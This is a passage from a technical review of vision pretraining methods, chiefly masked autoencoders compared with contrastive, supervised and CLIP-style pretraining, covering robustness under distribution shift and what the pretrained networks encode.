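Suppose that all training inputs lie in a subspace $W$. For instance, if every photograph shows a daytime scene, a coordinate for darkness might always be zero. The gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so training can change the weights only within $W$. If the loss has a minimum, there is only one minimizing set of weights within $W$, and training reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

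$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{data}} + \operatorname{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}},$$

where the first term depends only on the training data and the second is the part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$. Pretraining sets the initial weights, so it can affect predictions only for inputs that extend outside $W$.

An invented example applies this to cows and camels. Let $a = \pm 1$ stand for the animal's shape and $b = \pm 1$ for the background. The two match in every training image, but because of labelling errors the label agrees with them only 90% of the time. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, and is lowest when the sum is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The table shows the results for a cow on a beach ($a = 1$, $b = -1$), where a positive score means "cow".

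| Initial weights $(w_a, w_b)$ | Final weights | Score for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.1, 1.1) | 0, undecided |
| (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.6) | +1, correct |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.6) | −1, wrong |

When animal and background match in every training image, pretraining determines which classifier is learned, for better or worse. If the training set also includes images in which they differ, with the same rate of labelling errors, the inputs span both dimensions and all three starting points lead to the same classifier. This fits the planted-shortcut experiments, where supervised learning lost information about the shape of coloured objects only when colour matched shape in every training image.

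The theorem is only a guide to deep networks, which can fit the same training images in many ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks by altering ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuning two pretrained ViT-B/32 networks, one from CLIP and one from supervised learning. Two of the shifts introduced nothing new at test time. One used a colour tint that matched the label only in training, and the other changed how common the classes were. The other two shifts required extrapolation, because the test images had tints absent from training or were upside down. Effective robustness was close to zero on the first two shifts and substantial on the other two. Changing the strength of the bias made no difference.

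They then compared 55 pretrained networks with 78 trained from scratch on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion weights and was trained on two billion captioned images. On sketches, some pretrained networks had far more. They also trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the images in each shifted set, and used it to separate the shifted images that could pass for ImageNet photographs from those that could not. On both sketches and renditions, pretraining raised effective robustness more on the images that looked unlike ImageNet's.

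These results are averages over many kinds of pretraining, so they do not show whether a generative objective extrapolates better than other objectives. Some of the gain may also come from drawings already in the pretraining data.

The satellite dataset FMoW has test images from later years than its training images, and it represents regions unequally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50 to address the shift in time and retrained the last layer on region-balanced data to address the regional imbalance. Each step gave some effective robustness, and the two together gave the most. The steps mostly corrected errors on different images, which suggests that those errors had different causes.

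On this account, MAE's larger lead in FMoW's worst region is a little surprising, because unequal representation is a bias in the training data. But the training set has 1,582 images from Africa and 34,816 from Europe, so it may leave out many kinds of African scene, and classifying African images may also take a good deal of extrapolation.

Waterbirds is a harder case because its training set includes every combination of bird and background, yet worst-group accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 88.5% depending on how the ViT-B was pretrained. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so a network still has to generalize to others, and better features would help with that. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar account of language models that cope with spurious correlations by learning more from a few counterexamples. Ziquan Liu and colleagues also drew equal numbers from every group during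 training on Waterbirds, which itself removed much of the bias and left less for pretraining to affect.

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning set can be small as long as it is unbiased. In the CelebA face photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. Fine-tuning a CLIP network on the whole dataset gave little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then made a set of 64 images by pairing photographs of women with edited copies in which only the hair colour differed. Fine-tuning on this set gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though it contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy.

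### When labels are scarce

The 64 images were chosen for their lack of bias, but developers more often have only a small sample of ordinary training data. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* examines this case by training classifiers on top of frozen networks, using about 1,400 to 26,000 labelled images from iWildCam and 3,000 to 30,000 from Camelyon17. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B networks, averaged over three training-set sizes and with every class weighted equally. MSN is a joint-embedding method that masks patches in one copy of an image and matches its representation to that of an unmasked copy, without reconstructing anything.

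| Pretraining | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| MSN | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21K | 16.8 | 16.9 | 85.2 | 81.1 |
| CLIP | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |

With few labels, DINO does best in all four columns. On iWildCam, ImageNet-21K labels give the lowest scores, although in the 1,330-model study they nearly tied with ImageNet-1K labels for the best ViT-B results under ordinary training with augmentation. The advantage of supervised pretraining for recognizing animals therefore does not hold for every amount of labelled data and every way of adapting the network. The differences on iWildCam also shrink under shift. DINO's lead over ImageNet-21K labels falls from 10.6 points on the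 training cameras to 2.9 on new ones.

On Camelyon17, in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy at the new hospital poorly. Compared with pretraining on ImageNet-1K labels, MSN pretraining gives accuracy 3 points higher at the training hospitals but more than 4 points lower at the new one. Across the study's standard networks, a line fitted to in-distribution accuracy explains 96% of the variation in shifted accuracy on iWildCam but only 50% on Camelyon17. In-distribution scores for Camelyon17 would therefore have helped only a little in judging whether MAE's good result there is effective robustness.

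None of these networks learned by reconstructing pixels, so they provide only indirect evidence about MAE. MAE is usually at a disadvantage when a simple classifier is trained on frozen features, so its results on tissue slides may not carry over to a small labelled set.

More labels did not always help at the new hospital either. A classifier on frozen DINO features reached 86.4% accuracy with 3,000 labelled slide images, 83.9% with 15,000 and 82.7% with 30,000. Fine-tuning the whole network on all 302,436 images gave 81.8%.

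## Larger pretraining data and mixed objectives

Most of the MAE networks compared so far used ordinary ImageNet for pretraining and reconstruction as the only objective. Developers now pretrain on hundreds of millions or billions of images, and many combine reconstruction with labels, contrastive learning or the features of another network. These changes can raise accuracy under distribution shift for reasons that have little to do with predicting pixels.

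### Diverse images or captions

CLIP was the first model to show large gains in robustness to natural distribution shifts. Its accuracy drops about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, half as much as that of most ImageNet-trained classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tests whether this robustness comes from the captions, the contrastive loss or the training images.

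The study recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs to isolate the effect of captions. It then compared a network trained to match these photographs with their text and another trained to predict their class labels. Both networks showed roughly the same relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, so the captions added no effective robustness.

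In a second experiment, the researchers used the contrastive method SimCLR to pretrain a ViT-B on a varied collection of 15 million Flickr pictures, without their captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on the same collection. The two had similar effective robustness, but SimCLRv2 and two other joint-embedding methods showed little or none when pretrained on ImageNet.

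The study concludes that the variety of the training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. It did not test a generative objective, but its results give little reason to expect that changing only the objective would help much on natural shifts. One weakness is that the networks in the second experiment were far less accurate than the original CLIP, whose best versions exceed 75% on ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes it as an open question whether the loss, the data or the captions explain the robustness.

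*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) emphasizes training on images and text together. The paper defines a robust classifier as one that reaches at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Of more than 200 models, only CLIP's ViT-L and two similar networks, ALIGN and BASIC, met this standard on natural shifts, and none met it on artificial ones such as blur and noise. All three used contrastive training on images and text, at least 400 million noisily labelled examples, a large network and long training. Because the successful models share all four properties, the analysis cannot show how much each contributes.

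Its standard also favours networks with relatively low ImageNet accuracy. On the shifted images, CLIP's ViT-L kept 94% of its 75.5% ImageNet accuracy, while a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images kept 81% of its 88.3%, so both scored about 71%. CLIP-style networks can also classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without any training on ImageNet. In that case ImageNet is not really their training distribution, so a small gap between their accuracy on ImageNet and on sketches is less surprising.

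One result counts against the view that more images are enough for robustness. SEER, a joint-embedding network with about 10 billion parameters, learned from a billion images without text and kept only 68% of its 85.8% ImageNet accuracy. The main comparison includes no masked autoencoder.

### Adding labels or contrastive learning

Labels are the simplest addition to MAE, because they can come from the same images. Liang, Li and Marculescu (2022), in *SupMAE*, average the encoder's features over the visible patches and train a small classifier on the result while the decoder reconstructs the hidden patches. The total loss is

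$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}.$$

A ViT-B reached 83.6% accuracy after 400 passes through ImageNet and the usual fine-tuning. MAE needed 1,600 passes to match that accuracy. The table compares this model with other ViT-B networks and averages the four variants as before.

| Pretraining | ImageNet | C (error) | A | R | Sketch | Average of the four variants |
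|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 83.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 41.8 |
| None (DeiT, labels only) | 81.8 | 47.4 | 27.9 | 45.3 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| SupMAE | 83.6 | 48.1 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
| MFM | 83.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 | 42.2 |
| MultiMAE | 83.3 | 49.6 | 33.2 | 49.9 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| C2FMAE | 84.2 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 50.6 | 37.4 | 43.6 |

Across the four ImageNet variants, SupMAE averages 1.8 points more than MAE and about 4 more than DeiT, an older supervised recipe. SupMAE and MAE have the same accuracy on ImageNet itself, so that cannot explain SupMAE's lead over MAE. Compared with MAE, SupMAE gains 3.6 points on corruptions, 2.7 on renditions and 1.5 on sketches, and loses 0.4 on ImageNet-A. The supervised ViT-B from Kaiming He and colleagues also beats MAE on the three variants where SupMAE gains. Adding labels seems to provide some of the robustness that MAE lacks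 at this model size.

DeiT is a fairly weak baseline. The better-trained supervised ViT-B averages 41.6, so SupMAE leads it by 2 points. SupMAE's gain over MAE also depends on whose measurements one uses. In the 55-model study, an MAE ViT-B scored 49.8% on renditions and 36.4% on sketches. Compared with those scores, SupMAE is only 1.2 points ahead on renditions and slightly behind on sketches.

Contrastive learning is a more promising partner in theory, since it teaches the network to ignore some changes that reconstruction has to represent. Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, combine the two in a method called CAN:

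1. The procedure makes two altered copies of each image, adds random noise to both and hides half the patches of each.
2. A contrastive loss compares the averaged features of the two copies.
3. A reconstruction loss covers the hidden patches, as in MAE.
4. A denoising loss has the decoder predict the noise added to the visible patches.

The CAN paper compares CAN, MAE and SimCLR using the same architecture, ViT-L, and the same pretraining images, Google's JFT-300M collection. With a linear probe on ImageNet, CAN reached 75.4%, SimCLR 73.4% and MAE 64.1%. After full fine-tuning, the scores were 86.1%, 85.5% and 85.4%, so CAN's lead over MAE fell from 11.3 points to 0.7. With a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet, CAN led MAE by 6.8 points under linear probing, and the two tied at 83.6% after fine-tuning.

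Mishra and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned networks on shifted test sets including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. CAN beat both MAE and SimCLR in nearly all cases, whether pretraining used JFT-300M or ImageNet. They conclude that CAN is more robust, but did not adjust for ImageNet accuracy. The line fitted earlier to supervised networks predicts that a lead of 0.7 points on ImageNet would bring a lead of almost 2 points on ImageNet-R.

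The denoising loss contributes little to CAN's ordinary accuracy. In a short ImageNet run, adding noise to the input without the denoising loss raised accuracy from 67.9% to 68.6%, and including the loss raised it to 68.9%, so most of the gain came from using noise as an augmentation. The contrastive and reconstruction losses seem complementary, since training on both gave slightly lower values of each than training on either alone.

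### Targets from other networks

Some methods have the network predict more than pixels. *From Semantics to Pixels* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes C2FMAE, which reconstructs a map that assigns each pixel to a category such as grass or dog, then a version that outlines the individual objects, and then the image itself. During pretraining, masking first follows the category regions, then concentrates on objects, and finally becomes random.

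C2FMAE addresses a weakness of pixel reconstruction, which gives a large lawn more weight than a small animal. In Xiang and colleagues' table, it gains 2.9 points on corruptions, 2.3 on renditions and 2.9 on sketches, but drops from 35.9% to 35.2% on ImageNet-A, although they say it improves on all four ImageNet variants. C2FMAE is also 0.6 points better on ImageNet itself. That lead predicts gains of about 1.5 points each on renditions and sketches and almost 5 on ImageNet-A, so the small loss on ImageNet-A is a poor result.

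C2FMAE's maps and outlines came from existing segmentation networks, including one prompted with category names, so the comparison with MAE reflects outside knowledge as well as the order of prediction. Xiang and colleagues separated some of these effects on ordinary ImageNet, starting from MultiMAE, an earlier method that reconstructs images, depth maps and category maps in parallel. Their new maps and outlines added 0.3 points, the ordered decoder 0.3 and the changing mask 0.4. They did not repeat this analysis on the shifted sets.

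MFM trains the network to predict missing frequency components of an image. It has the lowest corruption error of the masked methods in the table, 4.2 points below MAE's, although its ImageNet accuracy is half a point lower. Changing the prediction target can therefore improve robustness to corruptions without improving ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-A, however, MFM scores 3.2 points lower than MAE.

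MaskDistill has much larger gains. Peng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of Masked Image Modeling*, hide about 40% of an image in blocks and train a "student" network to predict the features that a frozen "teacher" computes from the full image. The teacher is usually CLIP. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $t_i$ the teacher's features for patch $i$ and $o_i$ the student's prediction, the loss is

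$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M} d\big(o_i,\, \operatorname{norm}(t_i)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{norm}$ rescales the features and $d$ behaves like squared error for small differences and absolute error for large ones. The student sees only ImageNet photographs in pretraining. BEiT v2, an earlier method, instead predicts discrete codes derived from CLIP's features.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | A | R | Sketch |
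|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | MAE | 83.6 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| ViT-B | BEiT v2 | 85.5 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 45.6 |
| ViT-B | MaskDistill | 85.5 | 53.3 | 64.4 | 47.3 |
| ViT-L | MAE | 85.9 | 57.1 | 59.9 | 45.3 |
| ViT-L | BEiT v2 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 53.5 |
| ViT-L | MaskDistill | 87.1 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 56.9 |

At ViT-B, MaskDistill gains 16.1 points over MAE on renditions and 12.8 on sketches, while its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts gains of only 4 to 5 points on each. It is about 10 points above the supervised line for renditions and 6 above the line for sketches, whereas MAE is slightly below both. At ViT-L, MaskDistill is about 17 and 11 points above them. Most of the ViT-B model's 17.4-point gain on ImageNet-A is predicted by its ImageNet accuracy, since a rise of 1.9 points on ImageNet predicts a gain of at least 15 on ImageNet-A.

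This effect is far larger than any from adding labels or segmentation maps to MAE, but masked prediction is probably not the main cause. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, so its features carry information from a much wider collection than the student's training set. Even if the student's training images of dogs are all photographs, it can learn CLIP's features for dogs, which may also suit drawings of them.

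Two of the paper's controls help to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the masking, though both measure only ordinary ImageNet accuracy. In the first, Peng and colleagues removed the masking and had the student copy the ViT-B teacher's features for every patch. With a ViT-B student, copying was 0.3 points better than masked prediction after 300 epochs and 0.3 points worse after 800. With a ViT-L student, masked prediction was 1.4 points better. Masking therefore seems to help when the student is larger than its teacher and to matter little when they are the same size.

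The second control changes the teacher. These are the results for a ViT-B student after 300 passes:

| Teacher | Teacher's training images | Text used | Student's ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million, private | yes | 85.0 |
| CLIP | 15 million from Flickr | yes | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 15 million from Flickr | no | 84.1 |
| DINO | ImageNet | no | 84.5 |
| MAE | ImageNet | no | 84.3 |

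When both teachers were trained on the same 15 million Flickr images, the one without text produced a slightly better student than the one with text, so Peng and colleagues conclude that language is not essential. They leave open whether this holds for CLIP's private collection. As a teacher, a DINO model that had seen only ImageNet came within half a point of the full CLIP. Peng and colleagues report scores on shifted test sets only for the student of CLIP. If students of DINO and MAE teachers also did well on renditions and sketches, more of the robustness could be attributed to predicting features.

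### Pixel prediction on billions of images

Mixed methods cannot show whether pixel prediction itself benefits from more data. In *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining*, Singh, Duval and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary MAE on 3 billion Instagram images. They compared it with weakly supervised pretraining, in which a network predicts labels derived from users' hashtags, and with MAE followed by weakly supervised pretraining. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-L, and the same comparison on ImageNet-21K, where people chose the labels.

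| Pretraining images | Objective | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | MAE | 86.9 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet-21K | labels | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-21K | MAE, then labels | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| Instagram, 3 billion | MAE | 87.2 | 65.1 |
| Instagram, 3 billion | hashtags | 87.6 | 84.9 |
| Instagram, 3 billion | MAE, then hashtags | 88.8 | 86.0 |

When both methods use the same pretraining images, MAE beats pretraining on labels by 2 points after fine-tuning with ImageNet-21K images, but trails pretraining on hashtags by 0.4 points with Instagram images. Switching from ImageNet-21K to the larger Instagram collection adds 2.7 points for supervised pretraining but only 0.3 for MAE. This makes it more plausible that ImageNet-21K pretraining beat MAE on the altered test sets because of its extra images and not its labels. However, the supervised baseline here is somewhat weak, since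 the ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels in the 55-model study reached 85.8%.

Larger networks benefit more from the extra images. With ViT-B, MAE pretraining on Instagram and on ImageNet gave the same fine-tuned accuracy, 83.5%. With ViT-H, pretraining on Instagram gave 87.4%, compared with 86.9% for ImageNet, and a network with 6.5 billion weights reached 88.3%.

With a linear probe, however, pretraining on ImageNet gave higher accuracy. The ViT-L that Kaiming He and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet reached 75.8%, which is 10.7 points above the Instagram version. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.4% with ImageNet to 64.1% with JFT-300M, despite much longer training on JFT. The accuracy of a frozen MAE network seems to depend heavily on pretraining with images like those in the test, and fine-tuning hides this dependence.

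Singh and colleagues report accuracy on shifted test sets for networks that went through both stages and then full fine-tuning on ImageNet at high resolution, but not for networks trained with MAE alone. In the table, SWAG is an earlier network trained on hashtags without the MAE stage. ViT-G is a larger vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, Google's collection of 3 billion labelled images.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet |
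|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H (SWAG) | hashtags, 3.6 billion images | 88.6 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| ViT-H | MAE, then hashtags, 3 billion | 89.3 | 82.3 | 72.6 |
| 1.9 billion weights | MAE, then hashtags, 3 billion | 89.7 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| 6.5 billion weights | MAE, then hashtags, 3 billion | 90.1 | 84.0 | 77.9 |
| ViT-G | labels, JFT-3B | 90.5 | 83.3 | 70.5 |

At ViT-H, the network with an MAE stage scores 3.1 points higher than SWAG on ObjectNet, with slightly fewer images. This is the best evidence that generative pretraining can still improve accuracy under shift when it is followed by training on billions of labelled images. It is less clear whether the gain is effective robustness, because the network also leads SWAG by 0.7 points on ImageNet. Among the three networks with an MAE stage, a 0.8-point difference on ImageNet accompanies a 5.3-point difference on ObjectNet. At that rate, a 0.7-point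 lead on ImageNet would account for more than 3.1 points on ObjectNet.

Singh and colleagues also note that their 6.5-billion-parameter network is 0.4 points behind ViT-G on ImageNet but well ahead on ObjectNet. Part of that lead probably comes from the Instagram images, because SWAG, which was trained on Instagram images without an MAE stage, is 1.9 points behind ViT-G on ImageNet but only 1 point behind on ObjectNet.

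The number of images in the MAE stage had almost no effect on ImageNet accuracy. When Singh and colleagues ran that stage on ImageNet and kept the hashtag stage on Instagram, the ViT-H reached 89.4%, compared with 89.3% when both stages used Instagram. MAE appears to give the network a good starting point, while the labelled stage benefits from more data.

### Pixel prediction against current joint-embedding methods

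In 2025, two groups at Meta returned to pretraining on web images without labels. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained DINOv2, MAE and CLIP on the same 2 billion images, but only CLIP used the captions. The networks had between 1 billion and 7 billion weights (up to 5 billion for MAE). They evaluated the frozen networks mainly by connecting each one to a language model and asking questions about images.

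Average scores improved with size for both label-free methods, while CLIP's largely stopped improving at 3 billion weights. From 5 billion weights, DINOv2 could exceed CLIP's average without any text in its pretraining. At every size, MAE did better than DINOv2 on questions about charts and written text but worse on other questions. The objective therefore still affects what a network is good at, even with the same billions of images. DINOv2 networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet scored lower and did not improve with size, which again shows the value of more varied images.

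These results don't show that either objective is better for shifted classification. Reading a chart depends on small local details, and a frozen MAE usually does worse than a fine-tuned one on object recognition.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, make a stronger case for pixel reconstruction as a pretraining objective. Their network, Pixio, modifies MAE. It hides blocks of 4 × 4 patches, which are harder to fill in from nearby texture. Its decoder has 32 layers instead of 8, so the later layers of the encoder no longer have to do part of the reconstruction. It also uses eight tokens instead of one for information about the whole image. Pixio is pretrained on 2 billion web images, and the procedure samples an image more often if an earlier version of the network reconstructed it poorly.

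Yang and colleagues compared Pixio with DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2 and the current standard for joint-embedding pretraining. Both networks were distilled from much larger ones. Pixio has 631 million weights and DINOv3 has 841 million. With frozen encoders, Pixio estimated distances in indoor scenes more accurately, with a typical error of 0.268 metres, compared with 0.320 for DINOv3 and 0.465 for the original MAE. It also reconstructed three-dimensional scenes better and matched or beat DINOv3 at labelling image regions.

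One of their tests does involve a distribution shift. They fine-tuned each network to estimate relative depth on five synthetic datasets, then tested it on datasets it had not seen. The table gives the average relative error, so lower is better.

| Test set | MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes (NYUv2) | 0.054 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| Indoor scenes (DIODE) | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
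| Outdoor scenes (DIODE) | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Driving (KITTI) | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
| Animated film (Sintel) | 0.650 | 0.393 | 0.535 |

Pixio is ahead of DINOv3 on the first three and slightly behind on driving scenes. On the animated film, it is far behind on this measure but level on the share of pixels with a small error. Pixel prediction can therefore compete under distribution shift when the task is to recover the geometry of a scene. Classification differs because a classifier has to give a cartoon dog and a photographed dog the same label even though few of their pixels match.

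Yang and colleagues largely leave classification aside because they think networks trained with text now handle it better, but they argue that DINOv3's training data could make it fragile on unfamiliar images. They say its developers used benchmark images to search for similar training images and repeated some benchmark training sets, including ImageNet, up to 100 times. Any comparison with Pixio on ImageNet and its variants therefore needs care, because DINOv3 has had far more exposure to ImageNet. This exposure is not evidence that DINOv3 does worse under distribution shift.

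A fair test would pretrain a pixel-predicting network and a joint-embedding network on the same billions of images, fine-tune both on ImageNet, and compare them on renditions, sketches and ObjectNet at equal ImageNet accuracy. The networks of Fan and colleagues would be suitable for this test. The closest experiment described here is the JFT-300M comparison by Mishra and colleagues, but it used about a seventh as many images and an older method, SimCLR, instead of DINOv3.

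## What the pretrained networks encode

Benchmark scores don't show which features a classifier uses, so researchers have also examined pretrained networks directly, for example by measuring how much they depend on fine texture. If masked and joint-embedding pretraining produce different features, this might explain why masked autoencoders do well on some distribution shifts and badly on others.

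*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison. It concentrates on two ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet, one with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and one with SimMIM, a masked method that predicts pixels without a deep separate decoder.

### How far attention reaches

Each layer of a ViT-B has 12 attention heads. For every token $q$, a head assigns weights $\pi(k \mid q)$ to all tokens $k$. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information $q$ takes from each token. If $p_q$ is the position of token $q$ in the image and $N$ is the number of tokens, the head's mean attention distance is

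$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\pi(k \mid q)\,\lVert p_q - p_k \rVert .$$

The mean attention distance is 0 if every token attends only to itself, and about 117 pixels if every token spreads its attention evenly over a 224×224-pixel image.

Park and colleagues found much longer attention distances in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers. DINO resembled MoCo v3, while MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM. In the later layers of MoCo v3, almost every token had the same attention map, which traced the outline of the object. SimMIM's maps differed from token to token. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives mathematically a similar contrast between MAE and contrastive learning. Park and colleagues argue that long-range attention helps contrastive networks capture whole shapes, which makes their features easier for a linear classifier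 to use.

Shrivastava and colleagues seem to contradict this. In a pretrained MAE, they measured attention distances of about 80 to 120 pixels for all heads in all layers, and they conclude that MAE attends globally from the first layer, unlike standard vision transformers. For the comparison, they adapted a plot from Dosovitskiy and colleagues rather than measuring a supervised network themselves.

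Some of the conflict disappears when all the networks are measured the same way. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-Bs: one trained on labels, one on captions (CLIP), two with contrastive methods, and MAE and BEiT. All six had relatively long attention distances in the first layers and shorter ones around layers 3 to 6. The distances then rose in the supervised and contrastive networks but stayed lower in MAE and BEiT. Long-range attention in the early layers is therefore not specific to MAE, and Park and colleagues are right that MAE is more local than contrastive networks in the later layers.

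Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the claim that every MAE head has a long range. In all six networks, Walmer and colleagues found heads in which each token attends mainly to a nearby point in a fixed direction, so the attention distances of these heads must be short. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) also reports local heads at every depth of a Swin transformer pretrained with SimMIM. In *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025), an MAE network for face images attended mostly locally in its early layers and more globally in later ones, much like supervised transformers.

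One possible explanation is that MAE's standard implementation shuffles the tokens before removing the hidden ones. Distances computed from the shuffled order would be near 117 pixels for most heads, whatever the heads did. Shrivastava and colleagues do not say whether they restored the original order, so this is a guess. Most of the evidence indicates that MAE has a mixture of local and global heads.

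### Texture, shape and frequency

Park and colleagues also measured spatial frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the grid of tokens in each layer. Low frequencies carry broad structure, such as an animal's outline, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. They found stronger high frequencies in SimMIM than in MoCo v3. SimMIM's last layers act as a decoder, which weakens the high frequencies. MAE has a separate decoder, so its encoder mostly keeps them.

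This is indirect evidence about texture, because the grid has only one point for every 16-pixel patch. The highest frequency it can capture is a change from one patch to the next, which is much coarser than the texture of fur.

Park and colleagues ran two more direct tests on altered images. The first used Stylized ImageNet, which alters the images' textures, to measure how much a network relies on shape or texture. Compared with a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, MoCo v3 relied more on shape and SimMIM more on texture. The second test added random noise from one narrow band of frequencies at a time. High-frequency noise lowered SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's. The paper reports a supervised comparison only for the shape test.

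Both tests used linear probes. With fine-tuned networks, the differences were in the same direction but considerably smaller. Most of the ImageNet results for MAE come from fine-tuned networks, so the linear-probe results probably exaggerate how much texture matters in those results.

Peng and colleagues report instead that masked image modeling makes networks rely more on shape. Both findings can be true, because Peng's networks learned to predict the features of contrastive teacher models such as CLIP, while SimMIM networks learn to predict pixels. The reliance on texture seems to come more from the prediction target than from masking.

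Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) likewise find in *Improving Pixel-based MIM by Reducing Wasted Modeling Capability* that pixel-based methods favour high-frequency detail, which they consider a waste of capacity. But some of that detail is useful. When He and colleagues removed fine detail by having MAE predict only the largest principal components of each patch, fine-tuned accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. Predicting normalized pixels, which have stronger local contrast, worked better than predicting plain ones.

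### Where class information sits

Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, compared MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO layer by layer, using ViT-Bs pretrained on ImageNet. Their measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ contain the features that two layers compute for the same images, with the mean subtracted, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

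where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 when the two sets of features differ only by rotation and scale, and it falls towards 0 as they become unrelated.

MoCo v3 and DINO had very similar features except in the last few layers, and both differed from MAE from the early layers on. The first quarter of MAE's layers resembled the first half of the layers in the other two. The differences were largest in the attention and normalization layers. A joint-embedding transformer was more similar to a joint-embedding convolutional network than to MAE, so the pretraining objective influenced the features more than the architecture did.

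To find out where the networks encode information about classes, Shekhar and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the class token, an extra token that can gather information about the whole image. The table gives the classifiers' ImageNet accuracy in percent, using this token from one or more layers.

| Pretraining | Last layer | Last layer and best earlier layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
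| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

The joint-embedding networks have almost all of their usable class information in the last layer, while MAE has it spread over several layers. Giving the linear probe access to all of MAE's layers adds 2.4 points, and using a three-layer nonlinear classifier on the last layer alone adds 1.3. Even with all layers, MAE is still 7.7 points behind DINO's last layer, so the location of the information explains only part of MAE's weakness under linear probing.

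After fine-tuning, the earlier layers held no class information that the last layer lacked, which means fine-tuning had moved this information to the end of the network. Fine-tuning also made MAE's features much more like those of a pretrained MoCo v3 that had not been fine-tuned, with the largest change in the attention layers. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that networks differ less after fine-tuning.

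Before fine-tuning, the networks also make different mistakes. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers*, an earlier workshop paper by Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, compared predictions from linear probes. MoCo v3's predictions agreed more often with DINO's (an F1 score of 0.93) than with MAE's (0.88). Neither paper includes a supervised network trained from scratch or any shifted test images, so the layer measurements show how the objectives differ but not which one gives more robust features.

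### Augmentation and learned invariance

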